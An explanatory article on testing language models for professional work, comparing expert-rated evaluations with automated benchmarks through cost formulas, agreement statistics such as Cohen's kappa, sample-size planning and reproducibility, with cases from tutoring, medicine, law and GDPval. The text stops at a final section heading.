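# Expert ratings and automated benchmarks for testing language models in professional work: costs and validity

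## Two ways of testing a model for professional work

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now tutor pupils, answer patients' questions, draft contracts and write financial reports. There are broadly two ways to test how well a model does such work. In an expert-rated evaluation, qualified professionals (teachers, doctors, lawyers) judge the model's answers, documents or conversations. In an automated test, a computer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results without a person, so anyone can rerun the same test on any other model. Most benchmarks are automated tests. Expert ratings are closer to how professions judge their own members, but the experts have to be paid again for every model, and developers release new models every few weeks.

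A group at the initiative AI-for-Education faced this problem in June 2025, when it wanted to compare models for use in schools. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) first reviewed earlier work. The most thorough came from Google, where 228 experts made 10,192 assessments of tutoring conversations in one study. Lelièvre and colleagues admired the approach but concluded that it was too costly to use repeatedly on a wide range of models. They therefore built the Pedagogy Benchmark from multiple-choice questions in Chilean teachers' exams and ran it on 97 models.

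The arithmetic behind that decision is the same in every profession. An evaluation has a fixed cost, F, to build it and a marginal cost, m, for each model tested, so testing n models costs F + n × m. In an invented example, an exam costs $20,000 to write and $5 to run on each model, while a round of teacher ratings costs $5,000 to prepare and $20,000 per model. Testing one model costs $20,005 with the exam and $25,000 with the teachers, close enough that many people would pay for the teachers. Testing 97 models costs $20,485 with the exam and $1,945,000 with the teachers.

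At that point the exam becomes a proxy, an automated test used in place of expert ratings or results with real users, which are too expensive to collect often enough. Whether the savings are worthwhile depends on how closely the exam scores track the ratings or results they replace.

### One pupil, five tests

Many kinds of test fall between an exam and a full study with people. Suppose an eleven-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and then the bottoms, writes 2/5, and can't see why the teacher marked it wrong. A school wants to know whether a particular model would help.

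The cheapest test describes the mistake and offers four things a teacher might do next: demonstrate common denominators, set ten more sums of the same kind, ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, or tell the pupil that the answer is 5/6. The correct choice in the exam's key is the third. (2/5 is less than the half the pupil started with, and a pupil who notices this has a reason to doubt the method.) The model returns a letter and a script checks it. Running hundreds of such questions costs little beyond the computing, and two people who run them will get much the same score. But the test involves no pupil, and the model doesn't have to come up with its own response. Question sets also become less useful over time. Leading models may score so high that the test no longer separates them (saturation). The questions and answers may also end up in a model's training data (contamination), in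 which case a high score may reflect memorization.

Without the four options, the model has to write the reply itself. Many different replies could be good, so the tester can't check for a single correct letter and needs a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, for what a good answer contains or avoids. The rubric for the fraction problem might give credit for addressing the added denominators, leaving the pupil to find 5/6, and ending with something an eleven-year-old can do. A teacher could mark replies against this rubric, but in an automated test another language model, called the model judge, does so. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring, gives each problem its own rubric with six dimensions, one of which penalises replies that give the full solution.

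Writing a rubric requires decisions that writing a multiple-choice key doesn't, such as how many criteria an answer must meet. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws both multiple-choice items and open tasks from published case studies of pupils who refuse work, withdraw or get upset. An open answer passes if it meets at least one criterion. The criteria are alternative approaches supported by the case study, and requiring all of them could favour broad, abstract replies over one clear step. For medical advice, requiring every criterion could be defensible, since a single missing warning may harm the patient. Open tasks are more realistic, but each one needs a rubric, which is mostly a fixed cost, and every run adds the cost of the judge's computing. It is also uncertain whether the judge marks as a teacher would, a problem that doesn't arise with an answer key.

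A tutoring session usually takes more than one message, and a pupil may answer a good first question with only "dunno". To test how the model responds to the pupil's replies, the tester can have a second language model play the pupil, as a simulated user. Its instructions might say that it is eleven, believes you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, types in short bursts, and drops the belief only when it meets a case where the method plainly fails. Every model under test can then face a pupil with the same misconception and the same history, which would not be possible with real children. The tester can also have the simulated pupil create difficulties on purpose. In *SIT-Eval* (2026), the model playing the pupil sets up situations that test each teaching rule.

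Computing costs rise because two models must converse and a third usually scores the conversation, but they remain small next to a teacher's wages. The more serious problem is that the simulated pupil may not behave like a real one. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tutoring models, lists faults such as fake confusion and revealing competence or answers that the pupil isn't supposed to have, all of which make the tutor look better than it is.

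In the fourth test, a person talks with an AI tutor and teachers rate the conversation. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the choices involved in planning such evaluations at Google. Real learners produce the most valid conversations, but they are hard to recruit, testers can't control how they use the tutor, and it is difficult to justify giving them one that may be poor. Paid role-players are always available and can give informed consent, but an adult who can add fractions is only pretending to be stuck. Testers also have to choose between pupils and teachers as raters. Pupils are easier to find and can say whether they felt helped, but they can't always judge the teaching or spot an error in it.

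Teachers can score each conversation on its own, or they can read two from different models and say which is better. The second method is called pairwise comparison, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing is slower, and the order of the two conversations can sway the rater, but raters don't have to agree on what a "4 out of 5" means. A win rate measures only relative quality, so a model can win 80% of its comparisons against a very bad tutor and still be a bad tutor.

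Nearly all the cost of this fourth test recurs with each model tested. What a pupil types depends on what the tutor has just said, so transcripts from an earlier model can't be used to judge a new one. People have to hold new conversations, and teachers have to read them.

None of this establishes whether the child can add fractions, which would take a trial that measures learning. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *StudentBench*, using questions in the style of the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. Each student took a 27-question pre-test, then was randomly assigned to spend an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Students then took a post-test of the same length, with different questions and no help. The learning gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score, and the video group shows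 how much scores rise without tutoring. To recruit participants, the researchers invited about 70,000 students.

Trials with children take more arranging, and the arrangements can change what is being tested. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a tutoring model in five UK secondary schools. Expert tutors checked each message the model drafted and revised it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial measured the model with a supervisor, which a school doesn't get if it simply gives pupils a login.

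Trials also take time, and the model must stay the same while they run. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) tells evaluators to test one frozen version of a product, or a few. Northcutt and colleagues measured learning only straight after the session, partly because models improve so fast that a study of what students retain may describe an obsolete tutor by the time it is published. For similar reasons, *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from the research centre J-PAL, recommends that funders match the evaluation to the product's stage of development and not demand impact trials too early.

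### Knowing what to do and doing it

The multiple-choice question about 2/5 tests professional knowledge, the ability to recognise the right strategy in a list. The conversations test whether the model can carry out the strategy with a person, which is professional practice. Lelièvre and colleagues claim only that their benchmark tests professional knowledge. A model that can identify the best of four teaching strategies may still be unable to explain a concept step by step to a pupil who keeps responding.

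There are good reasons to expect a gap. The exam question already includes the diagnosis of the mistake and the comparison with 1/2. In a conversation, the tutor has to work out from a few badly typed words that the pupil is adding denominators, think of the comparison, put it in language a child can follow, and then wait. Waiting may be the hard part for a language model. As Jurenka and colleagues point out, developers train models to be "helpful" in a way that often conflicts with teaching, and when a child asks for the answer, the reply that looks most helpful is 5/6. A model could therefore pick "do not reveal the solution" in every exam question and still reveal it in every conversation.

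Medical schools face the same problem with human candidates. In 1990 the medical educator George Miller pictured clinical competence as a pyramid, with knowledge at the base, then the ability to apply it, then the ability to show it in a staged consultation, and at the top what the doctor does at work. Khan, in a guide to clinical examinations, describes that top level as the ultimate goal of testing. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review, makes a similar distinction for language models, sorting medical benchmarks into knowledge-based and practice-based ones.

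Knowledge tests still have some value. Lelièvre and colleagues cite evidence that teachers who know more about pedagogy also do better on many practical measures of teaching, and they argue that a model which behaves like a good tutor can probably answer questions about good tutoring. The second argument gives a reason to distrust a model that fails the exam, but much less reason to trust one that passes. Lelièvre and colleagues left testing the link between exam scores and behaviour for later work.

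### Reliability, agreement and predictive validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Results may vary because the model words its reply differently, a simulated pupil takes the conversation somewhere new, or a teacher grades more strictly at some times than at others. They also depend on which tasks are chosen. Khan notes that doctors do not perform consistently from one task to the next, so examiners have to sample broadly across cases. Similarly, a tutoring model's success with 1/2 + 1/3 is weak evidence of how well it will teach long division or respond to a pupil who has stopped typing.

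Human ratings also raise the question of inter-rater agreement, meaning how often independent raters give the same verdict on the same item. The raw percentage can mislead because raters agree on some items by chance. If two teachers read the same 100 tutor messages, and each marks ten as giving too much away, with five marked by both, they agree on 90 of the 100 messages. But two people who each marked ten messages at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Low agreement may mean that the raters were careless, that the rubric was vague, or that good teachers really do differ about how much of a hint is too much.

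A measurement can be reliable and still be useless. A script that counted the words in the tutor's messages would return the same figure for the same transcript every time, but as far as anyone knows, the count has no predictive validity. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the outcome that matters, such as expert ratings or users' results. A tester can check for it by running the cheap test on, say, ten models, collecting teachers' ratings for the same ten, and seeing whether the models that score higher on the test also get higher ratings. The expensive evaluation therefore has to be run at least once to find out whether the cheap one predicts its results.

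How much predictive validity a test needs depends on its use. *MathTutorBench* (2025) presents a quick automatic test of maths tutoring to help people decide which models to use and compare, and says the test should not replace human studies of learning. A test can have a fair amount of error and still sort twenty candidate models into promising and hopeless. A school that wants to know whether its pupils will learn fractions from a model needs a test with higher predictive validity.

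### Why expert ratings are also a proxy

A teacher who reads the fraction conversation can see that the tutor found the mistake, asked a good question and held back the answer. But the teacher can see little or nothing of what the pupil learned, since a pupil can write "oh ok" without understanding. Adak and colleagues use a five-rung ladder to rank what a study can claim about learners. Judgements of teaching quality are on the second rung. The higher rungs are, in order, effects on the task or the interaction, measured learning in real people, and learning that lasts or carries over to new material. The ladder doesn't rank how well a study was done, so a careful study of teaching quality can be better research than a sloppy trial.

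Northcutt and colleagues, who collected expert ratings alongside their trial, say that the ratings describe the quality of teaching, not how much pupils learn. Highly rated teaching may not produce much learning, because pupils have to do the work themselves and may nod along to an excellent explanation without learning from it. Teachers may also favor the style they were trained in, and learning science has no agreed list of best practices to correct them against. Similarly, a doctor can rate medical advice as correct and complete, but the patient's recovery depends on whether they understood it, believed it and took the tablets.

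Most automated tests are designed to predict expert ratings, so they are two steps removed from the outcome. Suppose that across many models, exam scores correlate at 0.7 with teachers' ratings, and the ratings correlate at 0.7 with learning gains, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. If exam scores are related to learning gains only through the ratings, the correlation between them is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Without that assumption, it could be anything from −0.02 to 1, so exam scores might have no linear relation to learning gains at all. (For correlations a and b, the limits are ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).)

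The Center for Global Development therefore advises people who run impact studies to measure true outcomes rather than proxies. It accepts that product teams can't wait for those outcomes. It thinks no single early measure reliably predicts the long-term result, so it suggests a "surrogate index", which combines several early measures, such as how people use a product and whether their behaviour changes, into one forecast.

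Still, experts can notice faults that outcome data don't show. A trial with a few hundred pupils will probably miss a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, but a teacher who reads that conversation can tell without a control group that something went wrong, and can often say what. In some professions, usable outcome data are rare. A badly drafted contract clause may do no damage unless the parties fall out ten years later, and until then a lawyer's opinion is the best measure of it.

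## Running an expert-rated evaluation and counting its cost

To compare two models by expert opinion, a tester has to give both the same work, hide which model did what, and collect enough verdicts that one eccentric rater can't decide the result. *LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google's team compared LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for tutoring, with three general-purpose models. The evaluation shows how much organising this takes, and Lelièvre and colleagues thought it too costly to repeat on many models. Its procedure is still worth copying, although all four models are now obsolete.

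### Rating conversations

The team first asked education companies, schools and Google's own product groups how they wanted to use AI tutors. It turned their answers into a scenario template, which staff filled in 49 times. Each scenario sets out the subject, the learner's goal and temperament, any study material, the learner's opening message and a plan for the rest of the conversation. It also includes the instructions a school or company would give the tutor.

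In one scenario, a student has written a Python program that miscounts the vowels, consonants and capital letters in a sentence. The student wants a quick fix, gives minimal answers and asks no questions. The person playing the student knows that the program counts punctuation marks as letters, and has to check whether the tutor helps the student notice this. The tutor has been told not to give the answer. The LearnLM team says that without this kind of plan, conversations tend to meander and are a poor basis for comparison.

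Next, 168 experts, all with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors, played the learners. After a short training session and a quiz, each chose a scenario and acted it out twice, once with LearnLM and once with a rival, in random order and without labels. The software sent the scenario's opening message, so both models started from the same words, and the learner had to continue until each side had sent at least five messages. Because the same person played the learner in both conversations, an unusually patient or awkward learner affected both models. The second conversation can't be quite like the first, since the role-player has just been through the same problem, but the random order spreads that effect over the models.

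A separate pool of 228 experts with the same qualifications then judged the conversations. Each rater received a random scenario and a random pair of conversations from it. The rater read one transcript and answered 31 questions, did the same for the other, and then answered five more comparing the two. One of the 31 questions was whether the person playing the learner stuck to the role, which they did in 93% of transcripts. For another 29, the rater used a seven-point scale to agree or disagree with statements about the tutor, such as that it doesn't give away answers too quickly. The last was a request for comments. Rating was slow because the tutors' messages alone came to more than 3,000 words in a typical pair.

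Google collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments this way, with about three experts for each pair. (The totals fit together if an expert who read a pair made three assessments, one of each conversation and one comparing them. That would mean about 3,400 readings of 1,180 pairs.)

The second pool adds a lot to the cost, but using only the role-players, who have to fill in a questionnaire anyway, would have changed Google's result. The experts who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM to all three rivals. The experts who played the learners preferred it to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of them found LearnLM "a bit patronizing", which is probably harder to notice when reading a transcript than when taking part in the conversation.

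The team also ran a smaller version in medical education, where 18 medical students held 290 conversations and nine physician educators rated them. The results split in a similar way, with the physicians preferring LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro and the students having no decisive preference. A tester should probably rely on the expert readers to judge whether a tutor follows good teaching practice, but the participants' preferences may be a better guide to whether anyone will keep using it.

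### Comparing finished work

Many professionals mostly produce documents, which can be tested without anyone playing the client. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked people in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and estate agents, to turn pieces of their own work into test tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished work. The contributors had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task went through about five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the human grading covers a published subset of 220, five for each occupation. Each of these takes a professional nearly seven hours on average.

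To grade a task, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files, ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explains the ranking in writing. One of the pieces is the professional's own, which gives the win rate a baseline. The researchers took three samples of each model's work on each task, because quality can vary between attempts, and had three graders judge each sample. Of the seven models they tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

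The researchers blinded the grading as far as they could by removing model names from the files, but they left the content alone because editing it would have changed the work under test. Graders may still have recognised some of the models' work, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader with a low opinion of AI could mark such work down without reading it closely.

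Each expert comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the evaluation's limitations and offer an automated grader as a cheaper but incomplete substitute.

### The cost formula

For an expert-rated evaluation, the marginal cost m in the earlier formula, F + n × m, breaks down further:

cost = F + n × t × s × r × h × w

Here t is the number of tasks, s the number of samples of each model's work per task, r the number of raters per sample, h the hours each rating takes and w the raters' hourly pay. GDPval's design has 220 tasks, three samples per task and three raters per sample, or 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons for each model. At an hour each, that is roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. If the experts earn $100 an hour, evaluating one model costs about $200,000 and evaluating twelve costs about $2.4 million, excluding the cost of the tasks.

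The $100 is an assumption, but figures from Patwardhan and colleagues allow a rough check. The first time a grader saw a task, grading took 109 minutes on average, which they value at $86 using median wages for each occupation. At that rate, 1,980 gradings would cost about $170,000. Later gradings of the same task should go faster, because the grader already knows the files. But the researchers say that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost.

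Grading is also slow. Twenty graders who can each spare ten hours a week would need about ten weeks to grade one model, and the developer may have replaced that model by then.

Ranking several pieces of work at once lowers the bill. Suppose reading the request and files takes 20 minutes and judging each piece of work takes another 20. Comparing one model with the professional then takes an hour. Ranking three models and the professional together takes 100 minutes, or about 33 minutes per model, so the bill for twelve models falls from $2.4 million to about $1.3 million. The ranking also provides three comparisons between models at no extra cost. But a grader who misreads the request will get all the verdicts wrong at once, and ranking four long reports is harder than choosing between two.

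If the work is a conversation, the formula needs another term for the people who hold it. Google's 1,180 pairs compared LearnLM with three rivals, or about 393 pairs per rival if it divided them evenly. If a conversation takes 30 minutes and reading and rating a pair takes 45, each rival requires about 390 hours of role-playing and 850 hours of rating. At $50 an hour, that comes to $62,000 per rival.

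Fixed costs are substantial too. At median wages, the professional work in GDPval's 220 tasks is worth about $79,000, excluding reviews. Automated tests often have fixed costs of the same order, because experts write or check the material. Annotating and cleaning data for *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a test that spans many disciplines, cost $48,700 in payments to 38 experts. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 rubrics. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $92,000.

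With an automated test, however, most of the spending on experts happens only once. Physicians received about 860,000 yen (about $5,700 at 150 yen to the dollar) for roughly 80 hours of writing and reviewing 80 cases for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical advice. Commercial model providers charged $60 in all for generating answers and scoring them with model judges, excluding computing on the team's laboratory machines. Testing another model would cost a few dollars and require no physician's time. With GDPval's human grading, each additional model costs about as much to test as the last one.

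The same multiplication shows why experts can't check everything a model does once it is in use. Evaluators received $9.17 per assessment in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a study about community health workers in countries such as Rwanda, which has about 60,000 of them. If each asked a model one question every working day, checking the answers at a tenth of that fee would still cost over $13 million a year.

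### Hourly pay

Expert pay varies more than any other term in the formula. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid US physicians $200 an hour, and physicians outside the US $125, to judge advice on how urgently patients needed care. Specialists can cost more, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *ProMedical* (2026), which includes Chinese clinical tasks, paid its ten licensed physicians a flat fee of $4 per comparison, an arrangement that gives raters a reason to hurry. Each comparison took them about 30 minutes, so they earned around $8 an hour.

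Rates in law vary even more. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two experts with master's degrees from Chinese universities $15 an hour, through a data annotation company, to review consultations. *DLawBench* (2026) paid the equivalent of $40 to $60 an hour to legal experts who could review Chinese or English material and who validated its model judges. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used practising lawyers, including some at major US firms. It values time contributed through partner firms at $1,000 an hour and time through a data company at $125, for a total of about $48,500. Much of the work was unpaid, so the total is an estimate of what the time was worth rather than an amount billed.

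Pay rates for finance experts come mostly from news reports about people who train models but don't necessarily grade them. OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and grade AI systems, advertised the same rate for finance experts and as little as $10 an hour for bilingual experts, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026). Mercor gives its average as $86 an hour.

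Grading one model with GDPval's design would cost about $30,000 at $15 an hour, about $400,000 at $200 an hour, and nearly $2 million at a large law firm's rates. The cheapest raters save money only if they are qualified for the task. A graduate in Chinese law who is an excellent judge of advice about a Chinese tenancy may be a poor judge of an American merger agreement. These estimates also cover only hourly pay, so they leave out recruitment, training and work that the tester has to discard.

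The hours per rating are easier to control, since they depend on the form that raters fill in. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the research institute Fraunhofer IIS had people rate the same eight short texts by different methods, at €12 an hour. Scoring each text separately took 26 minutes on average. Comparing all 28 possible pairs took 61 minutes, and some participants found it exhausting. Popp and colleagues then estimated how many raters each method would need to tell four models apart, and put the cost at €169 for separate scores and €3,673 for comparisons. These estimates are rough because only five participants tested each method.

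Yang and colleagues found the opposite. Their lawyers spent less than half as long on pairwise comparisons as on scoring documents against rubrics. The two results are compatible, because a rater using a legal rubric goes through a document criterion by criterion, whereas a quick score of a short text takes seconds. The total time for comparisons also depends on the number of pairs. Timing a few raters on the actual form before setting the budget costs little and will usually be more informative than either study.

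### How many comparisons a decision needs

Two equally good models should each win about half of their comparisons, but in a small sample one can build a convincing lead by luck. In 20 comparisons between them, a given model will win 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so a 60% win rate in a sample that small is only weak evidence that a model is better.

The usual way to plan the number is to set two error rates in advance. A significance level of 5% means that the tester will declare a difference between equal models one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that the tester will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. If the true win rate is p, the number of independent comparisons needed to tell it from 50% is approximately

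N = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The table gives the result for several win rates, and the cost if each comparison takes an hour and the rater earns $100.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | $490,000 |
| 55% | about 780 | $78,000 |
| 60% | about 194 | $19,400 |
| 70% | about 47 | $4,700 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it, so expert ratings are affordable for finding large differences and very expensive for finding small ones. Before collecting ratings, the tester should decide how large a difference would change which model they choose. For example, if a school would switch tutoring models only for one that wins 60% of the time, it would waste money paying for enough ratings to detect a 55% win rate.

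These numbers apply when the two models are compared directly. GDPval instead compares each model's work with a professional's, and the tester then compares the two win rates. Telling a model that beats the professional 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time takes about 390 independent comparisons for each model, or 780 in total. If the same two models were compared directly, the better one would probably also win about 60% of the time, and the test would need only 194 comparisons. The shared baseline has other advantages, but it shows less precisely which model is better.

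These calculations assume that comparisons are independent, but GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model cover only 220 tasks. If a model can't read the kind of spreadsheet a task depends on, it will probably lose all nine comparisons on that task, and the last eight will add little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of ratings by 1 + (q − 1)ρ, where q is the number of ratings per task and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same task. Nobody knows ρ before the ratings come in. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons are equivalent to 1,980 / 3.4, or about 580 independent ones, which is enough to detect a true win rate of about 56%.

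Three ratings per task instead of nine would give 660 ratings, worth about 410 independent ones. Tripling the grading bill to get nine per task therefore yields about 40% more information. If the tester could find 660 different tasks, one rating for each would provide more information than the 1,980 ratings do.

Whether that is the better plan depends on the price of tasks. Let b be the cost of building another task and c the cost of another rating. For a fixed budget, the most informative number of ratings per task is √((b/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ). If a task costs $700, a rating costs $100 and ρ is again 0.3, a tester grading one model needs about four ratings per task. A tester grading twelve models can spread the $700 over all of them, which lowers the number to about one per model. Even then, it makes sense to have two or more experts rate some of the work, because the tester can't tell from a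 single rating whether other experts would agree with it.

Raters cause the same problem as tasks. Someone who dislikes long answers will dislike them in every conversation, so 50 ratings from that person provide less information than 50 from different people. Google's analysts used a regression that estimates how much the results vary between raters and between scenarios, and widens the error margins accordingly. Treating all 10,192 assessments as independent would make small differences look more certain than they are.

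### Why a rerun is hard

Even a tester with a large budget may find that the model being tested no longer exists, because developers update or withdraw models. Google compared the versions available on 1 October 2024, and developers had updated all of them by the time the results came out.

Saved documents partly solve this problem, because graders can rank an old model's report against a new model's. Saved conversations help less, because people still have to hold new conversations with a new tutoring model to test it.

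The raters change too. Experts leave, and their replacements may be stricter or expect more from AI than people did a year earlier. If a new model scores half a point higher than last year's, the tester can't immediately tell whether the model improved or the panel changed. Side-by-side comparisons reduce this problem, since a strict rater is strict with both outputs, but they don't remove it, because raters may also change their minds about what matters. The tester can slip some of last year's saved work into the new round and compare its old and new scores to estimate how far standards have moved.

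Testing more models also raises the cost, because comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 match-ups, which is six for four models and 66 for twelve. At $200,000 each, 66 match-ups would cost about $13 million. Google ran three of the six possible match-ups among the four models it tested, all involving LearnLM, so its results are only indirect evidence on whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better tutor. GDPval needs only one match-up per model because it compares every model with the same professional work. This works only if the tasks stay the same. OpenAI used an earlier version of the 220 tasks for one experiment, which tested requests with less context, and the win rates from that experiment don't match those in the main results.

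Researchers in language processing have organised a series of shared tasks in which teams rerun published human evaluations to find out how often they get the same result. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth. In one successful case, *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a 2020 study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-check by how well they covered the important points. Using 40 inputs and the original instructions, they got slightly different figures but reached the same main conclusions.

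This is encouraging but limited. The repeat covered one criterion, and ranking explanations of a fact-check is much easier than grading seven hours of an accountant's work. One success also can't show how often repeats succeed. Many evaluations may never be repeated, because the published account leaves out too much. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeated a study of translation errors, thanks two researchers for their assistance. It cites a paper whose title gives "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws" as reasons why earlier evaluations were impossible to assess.

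A repeated evaluation may also fail to match the first because it uses a different rating method. When Popp and colleagues ranked four models by each of their methods, GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the others varied considerably. Chance may explain some of this variation, since the study had so few participants. If a tester switches between rounds from scores to comparisons, a change in the middle of the ranking may not reflect a change in the models.

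A tester who hopes to rerun an evaluation should therefore save the exact instructions, the rating form, the models' outputs and every individual rating, and record how the raters qualified. Even careful reports leave gaps. *LearnLM* gives the sizes of its two expert pools as 186 and 248 in the overview but 168 and 228 in the detailed methods, so reproducing the study exactly would require asking Google which figures are right.

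## How far experts agree and what their preferences show

In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with people in 44 occupations, two professionals grading the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time. Picking winners at random would give 50% agreement. Disagreement between experts complicates replacing them with an automated test, because the test has to be checked against human verdicts that often conflict. GDPval's automated grader agrees with a human one 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than two humans agree with each other.

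The 71% figure counts partial agreement as well as matching verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and they defined agreement as 1 minus the gap between two graders' scores. If one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could most easily tell from a professional's, so ratings will probably get noisier as models improve.

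### Raw agreement and kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict, so the same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. In each row of invented numbers below, two experts compare models A and B 200 times. They disagree on 58 comparisons, and each expert prefers A in 29 of those.

| Both prefer A | Both prefer B | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
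|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 71 | 58 | 71% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 11 | 131 | 58 | 71% | 68% | 0.09 |
| 0 | 142 | 58 | 71% | 75% | −0.17 |

In the last row the experts agree less often than chance would predict, yet each of them prefers B in 171 of 200 comparisons. They agree that B is better overall but disagree about which comparisons A won. A low kappa is therefore a problem for someone who needs a correct verdict on each item, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to choose a model.

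Graders often give most answers the same verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked models' answers as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 89% of answers from the small Gemma 3 4B and 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was slightly lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66, because only 14% of its answers were correct, and two graders who marked nearly every answer incorrect would agree most of the time. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two groups of people gave identical scores on 97% of items but kappa was −0.01, because nearly every conversation received the top score.

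Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), for example, 0.39 counts as fair, 0.54 as moderate and 0.76 as substantial. The scale does not account for how unevenly the verdicts were distributed, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

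### How often a single expert is right

Agreement between experts also gives a rough idea of how far to trust one of them. Suppose that every comparison has a right verdict, the one a very large panel would reach, and that each expert finds it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

The solution is p ≈ 0.82, so each expert would be right about 82% of the time. (The equation also has a second solution, p ≈ 0.18, for experts who are usually wrong, which agreement alone can't rule out.) A majority of three would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, and a majority of five with probability about 96%.

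Under these assumptions, a perfect automated test would match a single expert on only 82% of comparisons, so a tester who expected 100% would wrongly reject it. Noise in expert ratings also pulls win rates towards 50%. If one model's work really was better in 80% of comparisons, single experts would give it a win rate of about 69%, and majority votes of three experts would give it about 75%.

The calculation assumes no ties, equally hard comparisons and experts who err independently. GDPval allows ties, so 82% isn't an estimate of its graders' accuracy. The other two assumptions matter more, because if they don't hold, a third expert may add much less.

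The first factor is how difficult the comparisons are. Suppose every expert gets the easiest 42% of comparisons right, and the other 58% are so close that experts in effect toss a coin. Two experts will again agree 71% of the time, but each is now right 71% of the time. A majority of three is also right 71% of the time, because every expert already gets the easy comparisons right and a majority of guesses on the close ones is still right only half the time.

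Real ratings probably lie between these two cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether models' answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly those where the answer was borderline rather than clearly good or clearly bad. Which physician was grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so unusually harsh or lenient graders weren't the main cause of disagreement. About 82% of the variation came from neither the physician nor the criterion. Some of that may be physicians who would grade the same case differently on another day, but the amount is unknown because none of them graded a case twice.

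Shared errors are worse than hard comparisons because they appear as agreement. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons an attractive layout leads every expert to the same wrong verdict, and that errors in the rest are independent. If overall agreement is still 71%, each expert is right about 72% of the time and a majority of three about 80%. Even a very large panel could not be right more than 90% of the time. The tester sees the same 71% in all these cases. To detect a shared error, the tester needs other evidence, such as a fact check or the results of people who used the advice.

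### Google's arena for learning

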